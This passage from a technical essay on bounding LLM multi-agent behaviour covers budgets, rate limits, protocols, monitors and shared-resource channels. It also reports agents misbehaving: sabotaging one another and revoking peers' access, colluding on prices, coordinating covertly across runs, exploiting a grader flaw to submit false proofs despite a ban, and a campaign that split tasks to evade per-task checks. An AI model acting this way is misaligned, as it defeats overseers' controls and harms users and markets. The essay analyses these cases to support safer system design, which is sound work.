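Switching was both fastest and cheapest for the GPT agents. For the other two models it was again a compromise that saved little. On average, a mesh round cost only 1.6 to 2.2 times as much as a ring round, compared with six times as much in the simulation. The simulation's figure was six because a mesh of five agents has twice as many links as a ring, and the simulation assumed that mesh messages were three times as long.

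The token totals count what the agents read but not what they wrote. Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas multiplied the Gemini totals by 0.75 and the Claude totals by 0.45 to fit them on the same scale as the GPT totals. Without this scaling, all six Gemini and Claude runs exceed 100,000 tokens.

None of these runs tested the guarantee, because nobody knew $\lambda$ or $c$ beforehand, so $B^*$ couldn't be calculated. For the Claude run that failed, Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas estimated both values afterwards and got a $B^*$ of about 120,000 tokens, more than the budget. Their theorem does not predict this failure, although they present it as a prediction. The theorem covers only groups that start with at least $B^*$, and a group with less may still succeed. For example, their simulated group would have succeeded with 800 tokens although its $B^*$ was 1,000.

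The assumption that every round reduces disagreement also failed. In the GPT group that used only the mesh, disagreement rose after rounds 7 and 9. Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas suspect that once agents nearly agree, hearing from everyone makes them change their positions too much. An engineer could measure $\lambda$ in trial runs and plan with the worst value observed, but this would give only a forecast, because a later round could be worse.

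### Cheaper groups and shorter messages

Other methods let costs vary but try to keep them low on average. *BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) chooses both the models and the graph for each task, given a budget in money. It first picks the strongest set of at least two models whose estimated cost fits the budget. A trained policy then chooses a chain, a star, a loop in which one agent criticises another's work, or a design in which a planner directs the rest. The training rewards correct answers, penalises overspending and adds a bonus for unspent money only if the answer is correct.

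The program could choose from DeepSeek-V3 and the cheaper GPT-4.1 nano, both now old. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, BAMAS got 95.3% right for $543 per million problems, while AutoGen, a widely used framework for LLM groups, got 95.4% right for $1,425. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, BAMAS got 82.6% right for $529 per million, while the MetaGPT framework got 82.2% right for $3,735. BAMAS therefore cost 62% and 86% less at about the same accuracy.

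Much of the saving comes from using fewer agents. Two DeepSeek-V3 agents in a chain, with no optimisation, got 95.1% of the mathematics problems right for $616. Optimisation mattered more on the programming tasks, where the same pair cost $1,037 and got 80.8% right. Very tight budgets reduced accuracy, and with the smallest budget BAMAS got 87.9% right in mathematics and 73.8% in programming.

When money was short, the policy tended to choose chains and stars, which have no critic that can trigger repeated revisions. It never chose the planner design, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the design's high cost and the risk that one bad plan makes the whole task fail. A planner that decides during the task which agent acts next also makes the cost harder to forecast, so in this case saving money also led to a more predictable structure.

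*MOC* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves tokens by merging messages. In most systems, an agent receives only the output of the agents directly before it, and those agents may have left out something important from earlier messages. MOC also gives the agent the original messages from agents further back, and it worked best when it went back two links. To keep the text short, software looks for pairs of messages with similar meanings, and a small language model combines each pair into one message that replaces the later one. The model writes several versions of the combined message, and the software keeps the one closest in meaning to the originals.

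With 20 agents, the usual method used 1.338 million input tokens. Adding the earlier messages raised this to 1.369 million, and merging reduced it to 1.249 million, about 7% less than the usual method. These figures count only what the agents read, and merging takes further computation. Accuracy gains ranged from 0.82% for DeepSeek-V3.2 on a general knowledge test to 6.77% for Gemma 2 27B on algebra problems.

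Merging has mixed effects on predictability. It removes some of the repeated messages that hinder parameterised verification, but the receiver may need to know how many times a message was repeated, as Talamali's robots needed the number of votes. Merging also places another language model between the agents, and that model can introduce errors. The original messages now bypass the agent in between, so an agent that catches errors can no longer stop them from reaching the agents after it.

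### Saving money and bounding behaviour

The budget in BAMAS is a target that tasks can exceed, because BAMAS estimates costs from a typical input length and the longest answer in 50 sample tasks. None of the 1,319 mathematics problems in GSM8K went over budget, but up to 1% of the programming tasks did, as did 3% of a set of harder mathematics problems at one budget level. A 3% failure rate hardly matters when the budget only limits spending, but it would be far too high if exceeding the budget were dangerous.

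To turn the target into a limit, the software has to refuse any call that would exceed it. Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas's live system checked the budget only after each round, because it could not predict how much the round would use, and the Claude group exceeded its budget by 8%. Software can calculate the most a round could use if it caps the length of each reply. When five agents in a mesh each read four messages of at most 500 tokens, those messages add at most 10,000 tokens per round to the fixed instructions. The software can then decline to start a round that the group may be unable to finish within the budget.

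A hard limit of this kind guarantees that the group eventually stops, but it may stop with work unfinished. An agent may have taken a payment but not yet sent the goods, or locked a file that nobody else can now unlock. The designer therefore needs to reserve enough of the budget for cleaning up, or let the software undo unfinished work.

A token limit also does little to restrict what agents do. A command that deletes a folder may take ten tokens, so 100,000 tokens are enough for 10,000 deletions. The designer has to count deletions to limit the damage.

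The number of tokens agents use may have little to do with how many actions they take. In Anthropic's job-queue test, 2.4 million requests got only 117 jobs accepted. The agents had started small background programs that sent requests repeatedly, rather than writing each request themselves. An agent can write such a program in a few hundred tokens, and the program then runs without using the language model, so even a very small token budget would not have prevented the flood of requests.

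A rate limit at the queue would have. One common design gives each agent an allowance that refills at a rate of $r$ requests per second, up to a maximum of $m$. In any period of $t$ seconds, the queue then handles at most

$$m + rt$$

requests from that agent, whatever the agent or its programs try to send. With one request per minute and a maximum of five, 30 agents can make at most 1,950 requests in an hour, whereas a single program asking 30 times per second would make 108,000. This guarantee requires no knowledge of the agents' rule. It does require the queue to recognise which agent a request comes from, since otherwise an agent could multiply its allowance by using several names.

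A rate limit can also cause bursts of requests. Agents that run on the same model tend to act alike, so they may all send their next request when their allowance refills. The software can prevent this by giving each agent a different refill time. Urgent jobs may still have to wait behind trivial ones unless some capacity is reserved for them.

Anthropic suggests a different remedy, a central forum where agents can agree on good practice. The agents in the queue test could coordinate only through the queue, so a forum might well help. But Anthropic adds that whether it does depends on the agents' instructions and motivations, and on how inclined the underlying model is to cooperate. A forum could produce a fairer division of the queue than a fixed allowance does, but could not guarantee one.

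### Typed messages and protocols

A typed message has a label and a fixed set of fields, each with its own permitted values. An offer, for example, might consist of the label "offer", an item from a catalogue of 20 and a whole-number price from 1 to 100. Software can check each message and reject any that does not fit the format. The software that picks each token from the model's scores can also prevent invalid messages by excluding every token that would break the format.

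A protocol adds rules about order. Suppose a buyer and a seller, both LLM agents, follow this one:

| State | Who acts | Permitted messages or actions | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Buyer | Request an item | Requested |
| Requested | Seller | Offer the item at a price | Offered |
| Offered | Buyer | Accept | Accepted |
| Offered | Buyer | Reject | Closed |
| Accepted | Seller | Deliver | Closed |

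With 20 items and 100 prices, only 4,000 complete conversations are possible. A model checker does not even have to go through them all, because the order of messages does not depend on the item or the price. It needs to consider only the five states, and can prove two safety properties:

- The agents never deadlock. In every state except Closed, one agent may act and the other is ready for anything it may send.
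- The seller never delivers without acceptance. In temporal logic this is $\neg\textit{deliver}\;W\;\textit{accept}$, where $W$ means that the condition on the left holds until the event on the right happens, or forever if it never does.

The liveness property that every conversation eventually closes needs another assumption, because an agent might never reply. The software can treat a long silence from the buyer as a rejection. A seller that goes silent after receiving an acceptance is harder to deal with, and the safest solution may be for the software to make the delivery itself.

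Small changes to a protocol can break these properties. Suppose a rejection leads back to Requested so that the seller can make a better offer. The two agents can now haggle forever, and a checker would find this loop. A message budget removes it. If the seller may make at most three offers, every conversation ends in one of four ways: the buyer accepts the first, second or third offer, or rejects all three. If every item and price is counted, there are now about 40 million possible conversations instead of 4,000, but the checker has only a few more states to check.

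Now suppose the seller may withdraw an offer before the buyer answers, and messages take time to arrive. The seller may send "withdraw" just as the buyer sends "accept". The seller then considers the deal cancelled, while the buyer waits for a delivery that never comes. People who read the protocol as a list of steps can easily miss this case, but a checker that models messages in transit will find it. One solution is for the buyer to treat the deal as cancelled if a withdrawal arrives after it accepts, and for the seller to ignore any acceptance that arrives after it withdraws.

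Messages in transit also limit what engineers can check. Daniel Brand and Pitro Zafiropulo proved in 1983 that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of finite-state machines that exchange messages through queues of unlimited length, whether they can deadlock. If a fixed format limits what each message can be and a message budget limits how many can wait, the group has finitely many states and a checker can search them all.

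### From one protocol to each agent's part

Session types are a way to write a protocol so that a computer can check each participant separately. Kohei Honda introduced them in 1993. With "!" for sending, "?" for receiving and "⊕" for a choice by the sender, the buyer's part of the simple protocol is

$$!\textit{request}\,.\,?\textit{offer}\,.\,(\,!\textit{accept}\,.\,?\textit{deliver}\,.\,\textit{end}\;\oplus\;!\textit{reject}\,.\,\textit{end}\,)$$

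The seller's part is the same, with sending and receiving swapped. If the parts mirror each other like this and each program follows its own, neither program can receive a message it is not ready for, and the two cannot end up waiting for each other within this conversation.

In 2008, Honda, Nobuko Yoshida and Marco Carbone extended the idea to conversations between more than two participants. The designer writes one description of the whole conversation, and an algorithm derives each participant's part from it. If the description passes certain checks, programs that follow their parts produce the intended conversation. Engineers can therefore derive local rules mechanically from the group's requirement for this narrow kind of group behaviour, which they can't do for swarms in general.

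Developers can't check an LLM agent against its role in the protocol before it runs, as they can with an ordinary program, but they can use separate software to monitor the conversation. This monitor tracks the conversation's current state, passes on the messages that the protocol permits in that state and blocks all others. It works rather like the barrier certificates that correct a robot's commands, since neither needs information about how the agent decides. The safety properties then hold for the agents and the monitor together, provided the agents can communicate only through the monitor. An agent that keeps sending forbidden messages makes no progress, so the monitor also needs a rule for ending such a conversation.

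The proofs cover only the form and order of the messages, not whether the seller owns the item, the price is reasonable or the buyer should have accepted. In Anthropic's test with a lying scout, a false report could have had the same format as a true one. A monitor can check a message against a database, for example to see whether an item is in stock, but only for facts that someone has recorded there.

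Fixed formats can also prevent useful work. In Anthropic's test with divided facts, agents could not have shared the facts that only they knew if they had been limited to voting for A or B. A designer can add a label for each kind of fact that agents may need to report, but has to anticipate every kind. A free-text field avoids this problem but adds 830 bits per 50 tokens. The designer can instead add a label that means "none of these fits" and passes the case to a person, which keeps the set of possible agent messages small enough to list.

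### Rules in the prompt and rules in the software

A designer can write any of these limits into the agents' instructions or have software enforce them. Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas's live system did both, for different rules:

| Rule | Where it applied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Read only your neighbours' messages | Software chose the messages | No agent received any others |
| Give each neighbour's view a certain weight | Prompt | Agents moved much more slowly than the weights implied |
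| Compromise in every round | Prompt | Disagreement usually fell, but sometimes rose |
| Stop when the budget is gone | Software, after each round | One group overspent by 8%, then stopped |

If the Claude agents in the mesh had followed the weights exactly, disagreement would have fallen by 75% per round, and two rounds would have been enough to reach agreement. It actually fell by about 24% per round, and the agents had still not agreed after nine rounds. Since the positions were lists of numbers, the software could have calculated the averages itself, and the guarantee would then have applied. But the agents' written reasons would have had no effect.

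Prompt instructions were still useful. When Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas left out the instruction to compromise, the agents often moved further apart, so they needed many more rounds or ran out of budget. It would have been hard to enforce compromise in software without taking the decision away from the agents. Prompts can cover goals that can't be written as a check, as long as no guarantee depends on the prompts.

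Enforcement works only if the agents cannot change the software that enforces the rules. In another of Anthropic's tests, three agents with conflicting instructions worked on the same computer with administrator rights. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by taking away the others' access. An agent could have removed a rate limit or a monitor on that computer just as easily.

Software also enforces exactly what the designer wrote, which may differ from what the designer wanted. For example, a shared code repository might limit each agent to two open proposals for changes and bar it from approving its own. Both rules are easy to enforce, the first with a counter and the second by comparing two names. With 80 agents, the cap allows at most 160 open proposals, which would have prevented the backlog in Anthropic's game-building test, where 80 agents running Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes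 and abandoned most of them. But an agent with two proposals awaiting review can't propose anything else, so the cap can stop work if nobody reviews.

The ban on self-approval is meant to ensure that somebody else has examined each change. Two agents can obey it and still approve each other's changes unread. If the designer forbids mutual approval, three agents can do the same in a circle. Assigning reviewers at random makes such exchanges harder, because an agent cannot choose who approves its work or whose work it approves. When Anthropic's agents searched for security flaws and reviewed one another's work, a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on each finding. Neither measure ensures a careful review, especially if the reviewer or arbiter runs on the same model as the author.

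## Influence through shared environments and unplanned channels

Limiting messages bounds a group's behavior only if its members cannot affect one another in any other way. In the formula $a = f(s, N, M)$, such a limit restricts $M$, the messages an agent receives, but not $N$, what it senses around it. Two agents are linked if one can change something the other later reads, even if the designer left that link out of the interaction graph. Shared files, prices or task queues create such links, and LLM agents have used them without being told to.

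### Coordination through traces

Stigmergy is coordination through traces that units leave in their surroundings. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the term in 1959 to explain how termites build their nests. Ants use stigmergy to find food. An ant that has found a food source lays a chemical trail on its way home, and ants that follow the trail strengthen it. The chemical evaporates, so a trail to an exhausted source fades.

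Swarm designers use stigmergy on purpose. In 2014, Harvard researchers demonstrated robots that build structures from blocks without a central controller, each reacting to the blocks already in place. Engineers have also coordinated unmanned vehicles with digital versions of chemical trails, according to *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026).

Paredes García (2026), in *Axiomatic shared-medium coordination for stigmergic systems*, describes the process as a loop:

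1. An agent takes action $a$, which changes the shared medium from state $m$ to state $U(m,a)$.
2. Another agent observes the part of the new state that is visible to it.
3. If the observation meets that agent's condition for acting, the agent responds.
4. The response changes the medium again.

Agents can influence each other without sending messages, through the traces they leave in a shared environment. Paredes García distinguishes traces that decay from traces that persist until somebody changes them. If a trace loses 10% of its strength per step, less than 1% remains after 44 steps, so an old error soon stops mattering. But an error in a text file stays there until somebody corrects it, and can mislead an agent that starts work months later. Most of the shared media that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists for LLM agents, such as documents, code repositories and annotations,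 also keep their contents until somebody changes them.

### What one shared file does to the graph

If ten agents form a chain, an error by the first needs nine rounds to reach the last. If all ten can also read and write a shared file, anything one agent writes there can reach the others as soon as they read it, so the chain becomes a full mesh. In general, a resource with $w$ writers and $r$ readers adds as many as $w \times r$ one-way links. A message budget does not limit these links, and a one-megabyte file can hold 8 million bits.

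Shared resources can link agents that never run at the same time. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate evaluation runs through public code repositories (Anderson, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Cooperative AI Foundation).

Agents may also notice one another through a shared resource and start to fight over it. In Anthropic's test, three agents on one computer each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another's work. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents used the same computer to make peace, leaving apologies in text files or commit messages. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce.

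### A store that agents took for their own

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested whether agents would use a shared store if nobody told them it was shared. In each run, four agents worked on short arithmetic tasks. The prompt presented the store as a place for the agent's own intermediate results and did not mention other agents.

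Two of the four tasks were halves of one calculation. In one run, the first agent had the number 861298, whose digits add up to 34, and the second had 659838, whose digits add up to 39. Both had to submit the product of the two sums, 1,326, which neither could calculate alone.

With GPT-6 Astra, both agents submitted the correct answer in 49 of 50 runs. A second researcher, who programmed the experiment independently, got 47 of 50. When each agent had a private store and the same prompt, the result was 0 of 50 in both versions.

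The agents may not have meant to communicate. They wrote down their own halves in every run, whether the store was shared or private, as agents keeping notes would. In the main set of runs, 100 GPT-6 Astra agents read a value that another agent had written, and none mentioned another party in its recorded reasoning, so a monitor that looks for plans to coordinate would have found nothing.

When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed the ordinary instruction "check your workspace again before submitting", the number of runs in which GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. An engineer who measured the agents' responses without that instruction would have forecast almost no influence between them.

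Other models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 agents read one another's entries in only 2 of 50 runs, mainly because they rarely wrote anything down. But when the researchers put the missing values in the store beforehand, Claude Sonnet 5 and the three other models they tested nearly always used them. A model's failure to coordinate in one test is therefore weak evidence that it will ignore useful information in another. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend giving each agent a separate store unless sharing is intended, and logging who wrote each entry. But their tasks made coordination easy, since the text named the missing value and the agents could look it up under that name.

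### Prices as a channel

A price can carry information as well. If sellers can set any price from 1.00 to 100.00, each price carries up to 13 bits.

Anthropic had three to eight agents compete by setting prices. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic then removed all direct channels, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

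Anthropic calls this collusion too, but identical prices alone don't establish it. Sellers that compete fiercely also end up charging the same price, close to cost, and Anthropic reports neither the price level nor the number of runs.

Making prices public can keep them high because sellers can see and respond to a cut. Suppose two sellers pay 10 per item and share 100 buyers equally at a price of 14, so each earns 200 per round. If one seller charges 13.99, it attracts all the buyers and earns 399. If the other then cuts its price to 11 and the first has to follow, each earns 50 per round. The first seller now earns 150 less per round than it did at 14, so its extra profit of 199 is gone within two rounds. A seller that expects this response has good reason to leave its price at 14.

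Experiments that measured price levels support this explanation. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which GPT-4 agents could affect one another only through prices. Prices settled above the competitive level, and they rose when the researchers added a concern about price wars to the agents' notes. Garra repeated the basic test with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect that depended on the instructions. When the prompt stressed protecting long-run profit, 76% of 21 runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% when it mentioned undercutting.

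If visible prices are the channel, hiding them should lower prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) scored prices from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit). Agents that saw detailed histories of their rivals' prices scored about 1, and hiding those prices roughly halved the score. Each setting had five runs, and the results varied widely between them.

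Hiding prices did not cut the link completely. In another of their markets, one agent could not see its rival's prices, but those prices still determined how much it sold, and it could infer from its sales that high prices were profitable. Prices there averaged 0.26, between a competitive level of at most 0.126 and a ceiling of 0.36. This was a single run, but it shows how a designer can hide a number without removing its influence.

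### A shared library spreads cheating

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, written in a formal language so that software could check the proofs. The agents had a public message board, direct messages and a shared library, to which the system added every accepted proof. The first agent to submit an accepted proof of a conjecture closed it to the others. The instructions prohibited cheating and warned that cheats would get no credit.

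The agents solved 37 conjectures in about an hour. Then one of them found a flaw in the grading software. The system added that agent's false proofs to the library along with the real ones, and agents looking there for good techniques learned how to cheat. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted submissions for all 34 remaining conjectures.

The agents reacted in four ways:

| Reaction | Share of agents |
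|---|---|
| Exploited the flaw | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Objected | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

One agent in the second group decided the warning was a bluff after seeing others cheat without consequences. The objectors checked proofs in the library, warned other agents, reported the flaw and organised a boycott. Some asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats and reopen the conjectures, but nobody read the complaints until the run ended.

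Two shared resources did the damage. The library spread the method, and the list of open conjectures spread the consequences. Most agents never learned of the cheating, yet they too ran out of conjectures to prove. Counting the agents that read a false proof would therefore have greatly understated how many the cheating affected. (Paredes García's model covers this kind of influence by including claims and locks in the state of the medium.)

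### The dispute over removing channels

The DeepMind researchers oppose taking channels away. They argue that agents without legitimate channels will set up unmonitored ones, The Indian Express reports. They recommend channels that people can monitor and audit, stricter penalties for repeat offences, and rules that the agents help make. According to The Next Web, they also argue that the objectors could detect the fraud and warn others only because they had access to the channels that spread it.

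Some evidence fits the first argument. In several incidents in 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to communicate and acted together. These incidents show that agents can find unplanned channels, but not that the agents looked for them because they had no planned ones.

The case study cannot settle the question because all 100 agents had all three channels. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but repeating the same conditions does not show what would happen under different ones. A proper comparison needs at least four kinds of group: library and messages, library only, messages only, and neither. Each must face the same flaw several times while researchers record how many agents cheat, how soon somebody detects it and whether agents try to create other channels.

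The peer auditing did not save the result either. The objectors understood what was happening but had no power to stop it, and the people who could have stopped it were not watching. Auditing also does not require agents to read one another's work, because a person or a separate program can examine the records of agents that have no contact with each other. That auditor may notice mistakes that agents running on the same model would all miss.

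Banning messages also differs from isolating agents, because agents under a ban may still share files or queues that they can use as a back-channel. Fully isolated agents share nothing that any of them can change, so they have nothing to build a back-channel from. Abrahamsson's private stores isolated agents in this way on a small scale and eliminated joint success. However, those agents had at most 20 steps and no other shared resource to try, so the result does not show what more persistent agents would do in a larger system where a link between them had been overlooked. The DeepMind researchers' warning applies when isolation is incomplete, as it can easily be.

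Isolation would also have prevented honest agents from learning from each other's proofs. A designer could instead keep the library but hold back new proofs. If proofs had entered the library only after an hour, or after a second checker without the same flaw had approved them, it could not have spread the cheating in 27 minutes. Agents could still have shared the method in messages.

### Safe agents in an unsafe group

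Anderson argues that the safety properties of single agents often do not carry over to groups. A group may lack a property that all its members have, such as accepting correction from people, and it may have dangerous abilities that no member has alone. His clearest example is a hacking group that used Claude for espionage in 2025. The hackers split the campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate agents, so checks on individual tasks did not reveal the campaign's purpose.

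A shared folder can cause a similar failure without an attacker. Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, while another can send emails but cannot read the records. Neither can leak the records by itself. But if the first writes a summary in a folder that the second can read, the second might include it in an email.

Checking agents in pairs is enough to rule out collisions between robots, but it does not solve this problem. A third agent might copy the summary from one folder to another, in which case no two of the agents could leak the records on their own. The designer has to check every path from the records to the outside world.

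It is still unclear how strongly agents lead one another into bad behaviour. Anderson notes that agents may already be misbehaving when they find an unplanned channel, which would make them easier to influence than most. He also warns that a single harmful text in a widely shared place could affect many agents at once, and that the danger is greater when they run on the same model.

### What to list before claiming a bound

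Before claiming that an error can reach only certain agents, a designer has to list every shared resource that agents can read or write. The list must include resources that affect agents without their reading anything:

| Shared resource | What one agent can change | How this can affect another |
|---|---|---|
| Files, code repositories, notes and caches | Contents and names | It reads them |
| Public prices or scores | Its own price or score | It reacts to the number or loses sales |
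| Task queues and lists of open problems | Which tasks remain and how long the queue is | It has less to do or waits longer |
| A shared computer | Running programs and access rights | Its programs slow down or stop |
| Websites and other outside services | Anything it can post or edit | It reads the material, perhaps in a later run |

For each resource, the designer needs to record which agents can write to it, which agents read it or depend on it, how much information it can hold and how long a trace lasts. The designer then adds the resource to the interaction graph as a node, with an arrow from every agent that can write to it and an arrow to every agent it can affect. One agent can influence another whenever a path of arrows leads from the first to the second.

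The designer can often break a path without removing the shared resource. In the chain of ten agents, a file that everyone can read and write adds as many as 90 one-way links. If software outside the agents lets only the first agent write to the file, it adds only nine. An error by the first agent can still reach everyone at once, but the other agents' errors must again travel along the chain.

This method works only if the list is complete. An agent with unrestricted internet access can read and write in more places than anyone can list, so a designer cannot claim such a bound for a group of these agents, however few messages they are allowed to send each other.
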